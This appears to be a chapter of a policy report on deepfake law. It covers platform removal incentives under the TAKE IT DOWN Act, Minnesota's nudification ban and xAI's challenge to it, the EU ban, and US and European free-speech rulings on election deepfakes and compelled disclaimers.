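A platform has much more to lose by keeping an image than by removing it. Suppose that keeping a lawful post is worth $10 to the platform, and that wrongly refusing a request carries a 1% chance of the full $53,088 penalty. Refusing a justified request then costs $531 on average. If *p* is the probability that a request is justified, removal is the cheaper choice when:

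*p* × $531 > (1 − *p*) × $10

This is true whenever *p* is above about 1.8%. On these invented but plausible figures, a platform that cared only about money would remove a post unless it was more than 98% sure the complaint was unfounded. Forty-eight hours is not long to become that sure, especially for a small site with no overnight staff.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shields platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, but gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. US copyright law, which has had a notice system since 1998, lets uploaders file a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. The Act does neither. Its criminal offence has an exception for matters of public concern, but its removal duty does not, so someone could use a removal request to suppress a newsworthy image even if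 publishing it was not an offence under the Act.

Supporters reasonably reply that the requester must sign the request and give contact details, which should discourage casual abuse. The duty also covers only intimate images, so a politician cannot properly use it against an unflattering speech. Delay harms victims more than it harms most speakers, because an image is very hard to remove once it has spread to other sites, whereas a platform can restore a lawful post.

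That last answer would be stronger if the Act required platforms to tell users when their content is removed and to consider their objections. The FTC recommends giving people who complain a tracking number and status updates. Orrick suggests telling both the complainant and the user the outcome, but only as good practice.

Nobody yet knows how often false or mistaken requests succeed. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, reject or later reverse, so the rate may remain unknown even with a longer record. Requiring platforms to report these figures would be an easy fix. The risk of wrongful removal is clearest for lawful adult content, where the picture is sexual and only consent is in dispute, because a moderator cannot tell from the picture whether anyone consented.

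### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota's HF 1606 bans nudification technology, so it applies before any image is made. It took effect on 1 August 2026 and was the first US law of its kind. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as part of a shift from penalising individual users to restricting the tools, and notes that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services.

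The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only pictures so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not nudify pictures for users or let users do it themselves. Advertising such a service is also illegal.

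Tools that require a user's "technical skill" are exempt. The law defines this as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement by a human creator. The exemption therefore protects an artist who paints a nude by hand in Photoshop, and the company that makes Photoshop, at least for its manual tools. A Photoshop feature that generated the nude automatically from a typed request would probably not be exempt.

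The people depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The penalties go into an account for crime victims, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the legislature's research staff.

The law does not require the company to have intended the result, and it makes no exception for consent. Both omissions became central to the lawsuit that followed.

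### What xAI changed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now a division of SpaceX, supplies an image generator called Grok Imagine. Its editing feature caused a scandal in the winter of 2025–26. According to an estimate that the attorney general cites, users created about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in the feature's first 11 days, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 appeared to show children.

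Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that, after the ban took effect, xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. Its systems also moderated over 10% more of the image-editing prompts from the state. xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, so the threat of penalties seems to have achieved something the rules had not.

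The 10% figure counts extra intervention by xAI's filters, but does not separate attempts to undress a classmate from requests to put a consenting adult in a swimsuit. The increase may therefore be partly protection, as the state can argue, and partly lost speech, as xAI can argue.

### The objection that the ban covers too much

xAI's main complaint is overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids a substantial amount of lawful expression along with the harmful images. "Intimate part" includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, as Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* points out. The company argued that the ban could therefore cover shirtless men, swimwear and political satire. It gave the example of an AI image of two politicians, J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

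The state accepted in its brief that the ban covers a picture in which software depicts a fully clothed man in a Speedo. It distinguished him from a swimmer who chooses to appear in one, arguing that people should decide for themselves how much of their body to show. This principle is coherent, but it makes the law broader than the phrase "fake nudes" suggests.

The state argued that the law doesn't cover parody because no reasonable person would take it for fact. The federal court in California had already rejected much the same argument about AB 2839. The state also argued that satirists can still depict a shirtless strongman with a program like Photoshop, but that option is open only to those who know how to use such a program.

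On consent, the state replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It compared the rule to a ban on software that breaks DVD copy protection, which a court upheld even though a teacher might want the software for a lesson.

In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026), who is no admirer of Musk, sided with the company on the law. Masnick called the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and contrasted it with Minnesota's older law on private sexual images. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2020 because it applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, in breach of a reasonable expectation of privacy, and because it had seven exemptions for uses such as journalism, medicine and research. HF 1606 has none of those limits. Masnick also objected that defenders of the ban keep citing child abuse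 images, which were already illegal and which a narrower law could have targeted.

The comparison is damaging, but copying the older law's consent rule would not be easy. A court can ask the person in a photograph whether she agreed to its publication, while the provider of an image generator has only the user's word. RAINN, a sexual assault charity, told legislators that fewer than half of the nudification apps in one study asked about consent, and a ticked box would not prove it anyway. An exception only for consent that the provider had verified would be narrower, and would still let the few adults who want such pictures of themselves make them. Exemptions for news, medicine and satire would be simpler still.

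The law has no intent requirement, which worries companies that try to comply. If users made a million attempts to nudify photographs and a provider's filter stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining 1,000 images would expose the provider to as much as $500 million in penalties. The state replied that xAI evidently knows how to identify and count illegal uses, yet has failed to stop them. That reply has some force against xAI, but it is less convincing for a smaller company with a good filter and an ingenious user. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind the constitution requires before an AI company is liable.

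### Where the lawsuit stands

The court records and news reports give the following sequence for 2026:

- **7 May:** The governor signed the law, which all but one of the 198 legislators who voted had supported.
- **27–29 July:** xAI sued and asked for an emergency order.
- **31 July:** A federal judge refused a temporary restraining order. Frank (2026), in *Order*, wrote that a delay of nearly three months suggested that the harm was not immediate.
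- **August:** The U.S. Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The state moved to dismiss the case.
- **4 September:** Judge Frank refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed the same day, according to the docket in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.
- **By 9 September:** The judge also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.
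- **2 October:** The federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, granted the injunction that the judge had refused.

In September the judge sided with the state on timing and on the balance of harms, which he found to tip "steeply" in its favour. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a company with a genuine fear of irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, but called those issues complex and promised to consider them fully when he ruled on the motion to dismiss.

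The appeals court did not decide that question either. Its order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relied on CBS. An appeals court usually grants such a request only if it sees some merit in the appeal, but the order does not show whether the judges doubted the law or just disagreed about the delay.

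MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the law as on hold, but it is less clear whether the hold covers companies other than xAI. xAI's original motion asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, so the attorney general might still be able to act against an ordinary nudification site. The appeal was still under review when Kosseff wrote on 4 November, and no later ruling has been found.

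### The EU's ban

The EU now also bans nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, under an amendment to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus, according to The National Law Review. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month.

xAI could respond to Minnesota's ban by switching off one feature for users in that state. A company that must switch it off in all 27 EU countries has more reason to remove it for everyone, though it might still prefer to block it by location. The EU ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by.

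### Can the authorities reach offenders?

The argument for prohibition depends on authorities being able to identify offenders and reach them. With sexual deepfakes, they can do this more often than one might expect. The women in Minnesota knew the man who had made fakes of them. In several US states, boys have used nudification apps on photographs of girls in their class and shared the results in the lunchroom or on the school bus, according to press reports that Minnesota legislators received. A school can often find out within a day who did it. Deciding how to respond is harder, since many of these offenders are children and federal prosecution would rarely be sensible.

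RAINN's legislative counsel told Minnesota lawmakers that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them, and the state based much of its case on this point. Police can enforce a criminal law only against a human offender whom they can identify and who is within the state's jurisdiction, and a removal duty applies only after someone finds the image. The attorney general compared relying on such laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak.

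xAI's own figures give some idea of how large the gap is. In a lawsuit against one of its users, the company said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio understates what police achieve, because one person can generate many reports, arrests take time, and xAI may not hear of them all. It also concerns child abuse material, to which police give far more attention than to fakes of adults. But even a tenfold undercount would leave most reports without an arrest.

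The state argued that these numbers prove existing laws do not work, but they do not quite prove it. The federal removal duty began only in May 2026, months after the surge in Grok images, and nobody knows how many images there would have been without any laws. A company that has started looking for such images would also be expected to report many of them.

Commercial suppliers are easier to reach than their users. xAI has lawyers, revenue and a well-known name, and it changed its product within weeks of a law that covered less than 2% of Americans. Five children have also brought a class action against xAI, and two Arkansas families have sued it over images of their daughters, all without the help of a ban. According to the attorney general's brief, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. The FTC has also written to 12 nudification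 services, but it is not known whether they are in the United States. A service run from abroad under a changing name could ignore both a letter and a fine, so regulators would have to put pressure on the app stores, payment companies and advertisers it depends on. Minnesota's advertising ban helps with this because it applies to anyone who promotes such a service.

Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Minnesota's law could apply to a website that offers a nudification program for download, but no company can switch the program off once someone has it on a home computer. At that point, only a ban on making or sharing sexual deepfakes can apply to the user.

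The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for punishing malicious use of deepfakes instead of imposing technical mandates. This is nearly the only option for open-weight models. A law against malicious use also applies whatever software the offender chose, does not go out of date when the software changes, and does not restrict satirists or adults who edit their own photographs. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's publishing offence is such a law, and the list of elements prosecutors must prove shows how much lawful speech careful drafting can protect.

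Punishing use alone works badly when offenders are numerous and anonymous and the tool needs no skill. A witness in Minnesota told legislators that a 12-year-old could make a fake of a classmate in the time it takes to walk between lessons. Few 12-year-olds would install and configure an open-weight model to do it. Tool bans can be useful even if they don't stop determined offenders, because many of the people who make these images are acting on a grudge or a dare, using a phone app that advertises on social media. RAINN's material put the number of people using nudification apps at 24 million in a single month, and a good share of them would probably give up if the easy services disappeared.

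Offences aimed at users and bans aimed at suppliers complement each other for sexual deepfakes, and a ban on nudification features would block few lawful uses. The case for banning tools is much weaker for election deepfakes, because the software that fakes a politician's speech also dubs films and makes campaign advertisements, and it has no obvious feature that a provider could switch off.

### Have fewer people been harmed?

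There is no good before-and-after evidence for any of these bans. The best measure would be a survey, repeated over several years, of how many people have had deepfakes made of them. Counts of arrests and removals cannot replace it, because they rise both when the problem grows and when enforcement improves.

Minnesota's ban has made a better test possible. It took effect on 1 August and the appeals court suspended it on 2 October, so it applied to xAI for about two months. If xAI restored the feature once the court allowed it to, the company could compare successful attempts to nudify photographs in Minnesota with those in neighbouring states before, during and after that period. This would show whether the ban reduced the number of fake nudes made with Grok. Measuring how many users switched to another service would also require traffic figures from the nudification sites.

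## How free-speech law treats bans and compelled labels

The appeals court that suspended Minnesota's nudification ban gave no opinion on free speech. Courts have gone further on election deepfakes. Since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. The Hawaii and Montana laws had let people publish a deepfake if they added a disclaimer, but US law also treats requiring someone to say something, known as compelled speech, as a restriction on speech.

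| Law | What a disclaimer does under the law | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Excuses satire, and candidates' deepfakes of themselves | Unconstitutional (August 2025) |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms must label some posts and remove others | Overridden by federal law (August 2025), appeal pending |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Excuses any deepfake | Unconstitutional (January 2026) |
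| Montana SB 25 | Excuses a deepfake | Blocked for two plaintiffs (September 2026) |
| Minnesota election law | Nothing: the law has no disclaimer option | Judge refused to suspend it (January 2025) |

### How a US court tests a speech law

A judge first asks whether the law singles out speech by its content, its viewpoint or its speaker. A ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. does not. A ban on using loudspeakers for election messages singles out speech by content, and a ban on using them to criticise the mayor singles it out by viewpoint, which is harder to justify.

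If the law singles out speech, the judge asks whether it covers only speech that the First Amendment has traditionally left unprotected, such as fraud or defamation. If it also covers protected speech, the judge normally applies strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

A deepfake is a kind of lie, and the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which a federal law made a crime. Four justices found that the government had a less restrictive option, such as publishing a database of medal winners. Two more applied a less strict test but also voted to strike the law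 down, because it punished lies that hurt nobody. Justice Breyer, who wrote for those two, observed that political lies are more likely to change people's behaviour, but that prosecuting them is also more dangerous.

Congress responded in 2013 with a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit. The same distinction applies to deepfakes. Someone who clones a voice to obtain a bank transfer commits fraud and has no serious free-speech defence. The state would find it much harder to punish someone who clones a candidate's voice to change votes, because it has to show more than falsehood and an intention to deceive.

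### Labels on products and labels on politics

Governments have more freedom to require disclosures in commercial speech. The leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned an Ohio lawyer whose advertisements promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that those clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the missing information, because a business has little interest in withholding facts about its own terms.

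Under the *Zauderer* rule, a required statement must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably relate to a proper purpose such as preventing deception, and not be unduly burdensome. The state does not have to show that it chose the least restrictive option.

The rule probably does not extend to political speech. A satirist who posts a fake speech is not selling anything, and a label printed across the video changes the work. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, Hawaii and Montana, even a law that only requires disclosure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

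Laws that require AI companies to mark their generators' output are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. A company that marks a picture as its generator's output is stating a fact about its own product, and a hidden watermark doesn't change the user's message. A visible label is easier to challenge because it appears on something the user may have made to express an opinion.

The limits of the commercial rule are still in dispute. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit heard argument on whether two California climate-reporting laws require purely factual, uncontroversial statements, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). The court had blocked one law during the appeal but not the other. A closer comparison is a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells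 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused xAI's request to block it, and that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal.

### Why California's ban failed

The plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta* were Christopher Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political memes. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 discriminated in all three ways.

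The law depended on content because it covered only deepfakes about candidates, officials and voting. It depended on viewpoint because it punished deepfakes likely to harm a candidate but not those likely to help one. For example, it would cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but not one of her pulling a child out of a river, though both deceive voters. It also treated speakers differently. Broadcasters, and candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, could use deceptive material with a disclaimer, while ordinary people had that option only for satire.

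California argued that the law resembled the traditional rules against fraud and defamation, but Mendez found that it went well beyond them. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 required only that a deepfake be "reasonably likely" to do harm. In defamation, only the person whose reputation was harmed can sue. AB 2839 also covered harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects", and it let anyone who received a deepfake sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it. Mendez thought this invited malicious lawsuits.

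Applying strict scrutiny, Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But he found the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. He listed public education; existing privacy, copyright and defamation laws; and fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. California's expert had testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes and xAI's chatbot Grok were already correcting false posts on a large scale.

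The judge may have expected too much of these alternatives. A defamation case can take years, which is too slow to help a candidate two days before the vote. In the experiments on warnings described earlier, many people who accepted that a video was fake still used it to judge the person shown. But California had the burden of proof, and the same experiments also weaken its case because they suggest that the disclaimers it wanted would only partly work.

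California also asked the court to uphold the law if its lawful applications outnumbered its unlawful ones. Mendez held that this comparison cannot justify a law that discriminates by viewpoint, because such a law discriminates every time the state applies it. A state therefore cannot justify such a law by pointing to the worst deepfakes it would catch.

### Why the satire label failed too

AB 2839 permitted satire with a disclaimer, and California compared the disclaimer to the notices that tell voters who paid for an advertisement. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld such notices under a test called exacting scrutiny, which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny.

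Mendez rejected the comparison with funding notices, which identify a sponsor. He wrote that a notice on a parody "would kill the joke" because it interrupts a creative work. He also cited a commercial-speech case in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a health warning that would fill 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks. California's disclaimer could fill the whole screen, so it might have failed even under the more lenient test for commercial speech.

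The state offered to drop the rule on letter size, but Mendez still refused to save the rest. His reason was that, with the ban gone, the labeling duty would have applied to satirists and to candidates who make deepfakes of themselves, but not to people who seriously meant to deceive.

At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, the video that had started the case. Mendez treated this as further evidence that the law was too vague, since satirists could hardly be expected to classify their own videos if the state could not classify the best-known example.

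### Why the platform law fell under Section 230

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and give users a way to report it. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating online services as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. State laws that conflict with Section 230 have no effect. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

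The main question was whether AB 2655 made platforms liable for acting as publishers. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for opponents of the law, quotes Judge Mendez's reasoning that removing a post is a publisher's decision and adding a label resembles editing. The reporting duty depended on the removal and labeling duties, and it also conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that protects services offering tools to restrict content. Mendez said in court that "no parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

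He also doubted that platforms could comply. They would have had to know what at least 866 candidates had really said in 2026, and perhaps what hundreds of thousands of elected officials across the country had said too. Rumble, a video platform that sued alongside X Corp., receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and checks it by hand. The law's 36-hour deadline would have given Rumble good reason to remove anything doubtful.

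Section 230 does not protect the person who made the deepfake or stop Congress from passing another federal law. Congress was therefore able to require platforms to remove content in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but a state that copied this requirement would face the Section 230 objection that defeated AB 2655.

The ruling may also threaten AB 853, a California law that will require large platforms to show users provenance data. If adding a label counts as editing, platforms can argue that Section 230 overrides this requirement too. California would have a stronger defense than it had for AB 2655, because a platform can display a signed record without judging whether a post is deceptive or what a candidate said.

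### Where the California appeals stand

California appealed the AB 2655 judgment on 19 September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in January 2026, and the opponents replied in March. The court does not appear to have ruled.

*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, protects X Corp. and Rumble by name. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service, and the other plaintiffs agreed to leave their constitutional claims undecided. Under an order by Mendez (2025), that arrangement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. If California won on Section 230, it would therefore only restart the First Amendment dispute.

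The state seems to have accepted defeat on AB 2839. It did not appeal the temporary injunction issued by the U.S. District Court, E.D. California, in October 2024, and Alliance Defending Freedom's March 2026 brief lists no related case before the Ninth Circuit. But the final order binds only the attorney general and the secretary of state, and it protects only the three plaintiffs. Another satirist could cite the opinion but not rely on the order. The order also does not clearly prevent a private person from suing under the law in state court, though a judge there would probably take the opinion seriously.

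### Why disclaimers did not save the laws in Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 seemed to avoid one of California's mistakes, because anyone could use its disclaimer. The act banned recklessly distributing deceptive election media, but exempted any item with a notice saying it had been manipulated. In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Anyone who had altered an existing recording also had to cite the original. The rules applied from February of each election year until the November vote.

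In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park held the Act unconstitutional. According to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, she found that it restricted speech because of its content and went beyond fraud and defamation, since it required only a "risk" of harm. The exemption for deepfakes with a disclaimer did not change either point. A person who posted a deepfake without one could still face prosecution or a lawsuit even if it had harmed nobody. The exemption also compelled speech, because speakers had to use the state's words or face a penalty.

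Hawaii argued that counter-speech and public education would be less effective than the Act. But its own expert agreed that people with better media skills are more likely to recognise political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching those skills would need more resources. Judge Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii also conceded that much of what the Act restricted was already unprotected defamation, presumably to show that the Act did little damage to lawful speech. Park took the concession as a sign that existing law might be enough.

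Montana's law also exempted deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. Judge Susan Watters still found that it discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch. The exemption changed little because the duty to add a disclaimer also depended on content. The political committee had to put the state's notice on the flyers with the added pride flags because of what the pictures suggested about the candidates.

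The state's Commissioner of Political Practices had said he would dismiss the complaints about the flyers. Watters held that the case could continue anyway, because the committee still had reason to fear enforcement. Lutey reports that Watters's order cleared the way for advertisements the committee had planned for the general election.

The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel. Watters relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. The order is also preliminary, so the state could still win. Until there is a final ruling, Montana can enforce the law against everyone else, including committees that send very similar flyers.

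The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) asked a federal court in August to block New Mexico's disclaimer law, which also covers advertisements with "materially deceptive media". Each order blocking such a law may protect only the people who asked for it, so similar laws can remain partly in force in state after state.

### Minnesota's election law

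Minnesota's election ban has no disclaimer option and no exception for satire, and a candidate convicted under it can lose the nomination or the office. Kohls and the legislator Mary Franson challenged it in September 2024. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) argued that it "criminalizes protected speech" and is vague and overbroad. They could cite a strong precedent from 2014, when the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions.

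In January 2025 a federal judge refused the challengers' request to suspend the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. Kohls had labelled his Harris video as parody, so in the judge's view the law did not apply to it and he had no standing to sue. Franson had shared the video without that label but had waited too long to claim an emergency. X Corp. brought its own challenge in April 2025. Neither case appears to have produced a final ruling on the law's constitutionality, and the law still seems to be in force.

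The two courts disagreed about the same video. The Minnesota judge thought its parody label was enough to keep it outside a ban on realistic deepfakes, but Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the California plaintiffs' satire for real recordings. A satirist who publishes nationally cannot easily predict which view the next judge will take.

### The states' best case

The California Attorney General (2025) defended AB 2839 as a ban on "knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm". This wording comes close to the exception that *Alvarez* left open, but the law California passed required only that harm be likely.

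EPIC, a privacy group represented by the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (*Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case*, 2025), offered a more promising comparison. As Mendez summarises it, EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) likened AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and against using a person's image without permission. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* accepted that governments may punish the impersonation of officials.

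The comparison with impersonation laws is useful because a deepfake, unlike an ordinary lie about a candidate, makes the candidate seem to be the speaker. A court can decide whether she recorded a speech without deciding whether her tax plan would work, so officials are less likely to end up ruling on political truth. Counter-speech is also harder when the false words seem to be the candidate's own. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws, and Mendez used the concession against the state.

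The opponents also dispute that deepfakes are a special danger. Alliance Defending Freedom cites an expert who found them no more persuasive than older kinds of misinformation, and claims that California never identified a voter who had been deceived. But in the AB 2839 case, Mendez described the New Hampshire calls as one of several "actual examples" of deepfakes that had deceived voters. Still, if a false newspaper story is just as persuasive as a false video, it is hard to justify a special ban on the video.

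### What a narrower election law would look like

The California and Hawaii rulings suggest several changes. A law with a better chance would:

- punish people who knowingly use a deepfake to misstate when, where or how to vote, or to intimidate voters;
- otherwise require proof of actual harm;
- treat flattering and damaging deepfakes alike;
- apply the same rules to candidates, broadcasters and private citizens;
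- let only candidates who have suffered harm sue, instead of anyone who saw the deepfake.

If such a law also exempted labelled deepfakes, it should accept any clear notice and not prescribe the font size. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, a comment on the Hawaii case, likewise urges lawmakers to look for effective options that restrict less speech and to take account of satirists.

A law of this kind could cover the New Hampshire calls if they were designed to keep people from voting by deceiving them about the process. It would not restrict Kohls's parody, but it would also do little about a realistic fake confession attributed to a candidate and released just before an election. The candidate could sue for defamation, but probably not in time to affect the vote.

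A new law this narrow is also less necessary. Hawaii already bans knowingly false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, whether it comes in a deepfake or a leaflet. A special deepfake law would mainly clarify the penalty or the procedure.

States might have more success in court with disclosure rules for official campaigns. A separate California law requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements, and it remained in force after the first AB 2839 ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Campaigns already have to say who paid for their advertisements, so the comparison between AI labels and funding disclosures, which failed for satirists, is stronger here. It could still fail, because disclosing how an image was made is different from disclosing who paid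 for it.

### Intimate images and the limits of the privacy argument

State supreme courts have repeatedly upheld laws on nonconsensual intimate imagery. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the defendant had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a video of her having sex with another man, then circulated it. Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's law, finding a compelling interest in preventing the serious harm such images cause and holding that the limits described in the previous section made the law narrow enough.

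In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Bethany Austin had found nude photographs of another woman in messages on an account linked to her fiancé's phone. After the engagement ended, she circulated some of them with a letter giving her side of the story. The court compared the law to rules protecting medical records and other private information, and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Two dissenting judges would have applied strict scrutiny, the harder test to meet. The supreme courts of Vermont and Indiana have upheld similar laws under strict scrutiny.

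These cases concerned genuine images, and their reasoning only partly fits synthetic ones. Unlike a leaked photograph, a fake nude doesn't reveal something the person had kept private, because software invented the body. A defendant could therefore argue that he had not invaded the person's privacy, especially if he had started from a picture on a public profile.

Defamation law does not fully justify a ban on labelled deepfakes, because a clear label removes the falsehood but leaves much of the humiliation. To uphold the ban, a court would need to recognise another interest, such as a person's control over the sexual use of her face.

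Other parts of the reasoning do apply to fake images. The Illinois court gave weight to its law's focus on private matters, and a fake nude of a classmate contributes nothing to public debate. The injury can also be similar, since viewers may not know that the image is fake and the victim may lose work or friends just as they might over a real one. Consent is just as useful for separating unlawful images from lawful ones.

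Cases about children support the argument too. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on wholly virtual child sexual images, but it distinguished them from altered pictures of real, identifiable children, whose interests are at stake. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the prosecution of a man who had put a young relative's face on a picture of adults having sex. That is the closest precedent for fake nudes, but states have a stronger interest in protecting children than in protecting adults.

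No state supreme court appears to have ruled on synthetic sexual images of adults. A law is most likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it covers realistic images of identifiable people, requires proof that the defendant knew they did not consent, and exempts matters of public concern. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's publishing offence has roughly this form, but Minnesota's nudification ban does not.

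Deepfakes of politicians are the hardest case. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a famous preacher because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. A realistic fake nude of a senator could be taken as real, but a defendant might still call it political ridicule. Courts will have to decide whether the message required a believable nude image or could have been conveyed with a drawing.

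### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression in 46 countries, including every EU member and the UK. It allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law, serve a listed aim such as protecting the reputation or rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights treats the last condition as a test of proportionality, asking whether there was a pressing need, whether the government's reasons were sufficient, and whether the penalty was excessive. The Court leaves national authorities some room for judgement.

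An American judge who finds that a law discriminates by content will usually apply a test that the state is likely to fail. The European Court of Human Rights weighs the competing interests in each case, so a somewhat broad law may survive if the authorities applied it sensibly. In *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the court accepted that fair elections may justify limits on speech around polling day that would not normally be acceptable. It still ruled against the UK because the spending limit went too far.

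A case from Ukraine involved something close to an election deepfake. During the 1999 presidential campaign, a lawyer named Salov distributed a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Kuchma had died. He received a suspended five-year prison sentence. In 2005 the European court held that this violated Article 10, because Salov had not written the story and doubted it himself, and because the punishment was severe. The ruling would help someone who shares a deepfake without knowing whether it is real, but would give much less help to someone who made one to mislead voters.

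Compelled labels are also easier to defend in Europe. A court would ask whether the label was a reasonable burden given the risk of deception, and the lighter disclosure that EU law allows for satire makes that burden easier to justify. A full-screen notice like California's might fail at the European Court of Human Rights too, but a small icon on a realistic fake speech probably would not. The court does not appear to have decided a case about deepfake labels.

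For sexual images, the court considers both freedom of expression and the right to private life in Article 8. In 2007 it ruled that Austria should not have banned the exhibition of a painting that put newspaper photographs of public figures' heads on painted naked bodies in sexual poses. The painting was satire, and nobody could have mistaken it for a record of real events. A realistic deepfake has a weaker claim to protection, particularly if the person shown is not a public figure.

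Article 8 can also require governments to act. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), somebody had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and the police had no legal way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the child. In 2021 it ruled against Russia for failing to protect a woman whose intimate photographs had appeared on fake social media profiles. A victim of sexual deepfakes in Europe could therefore bring a case against a government whose laws were too weak, while the First Amendment gives an American victim no comparable claim.

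## What advertising disclosure achieved

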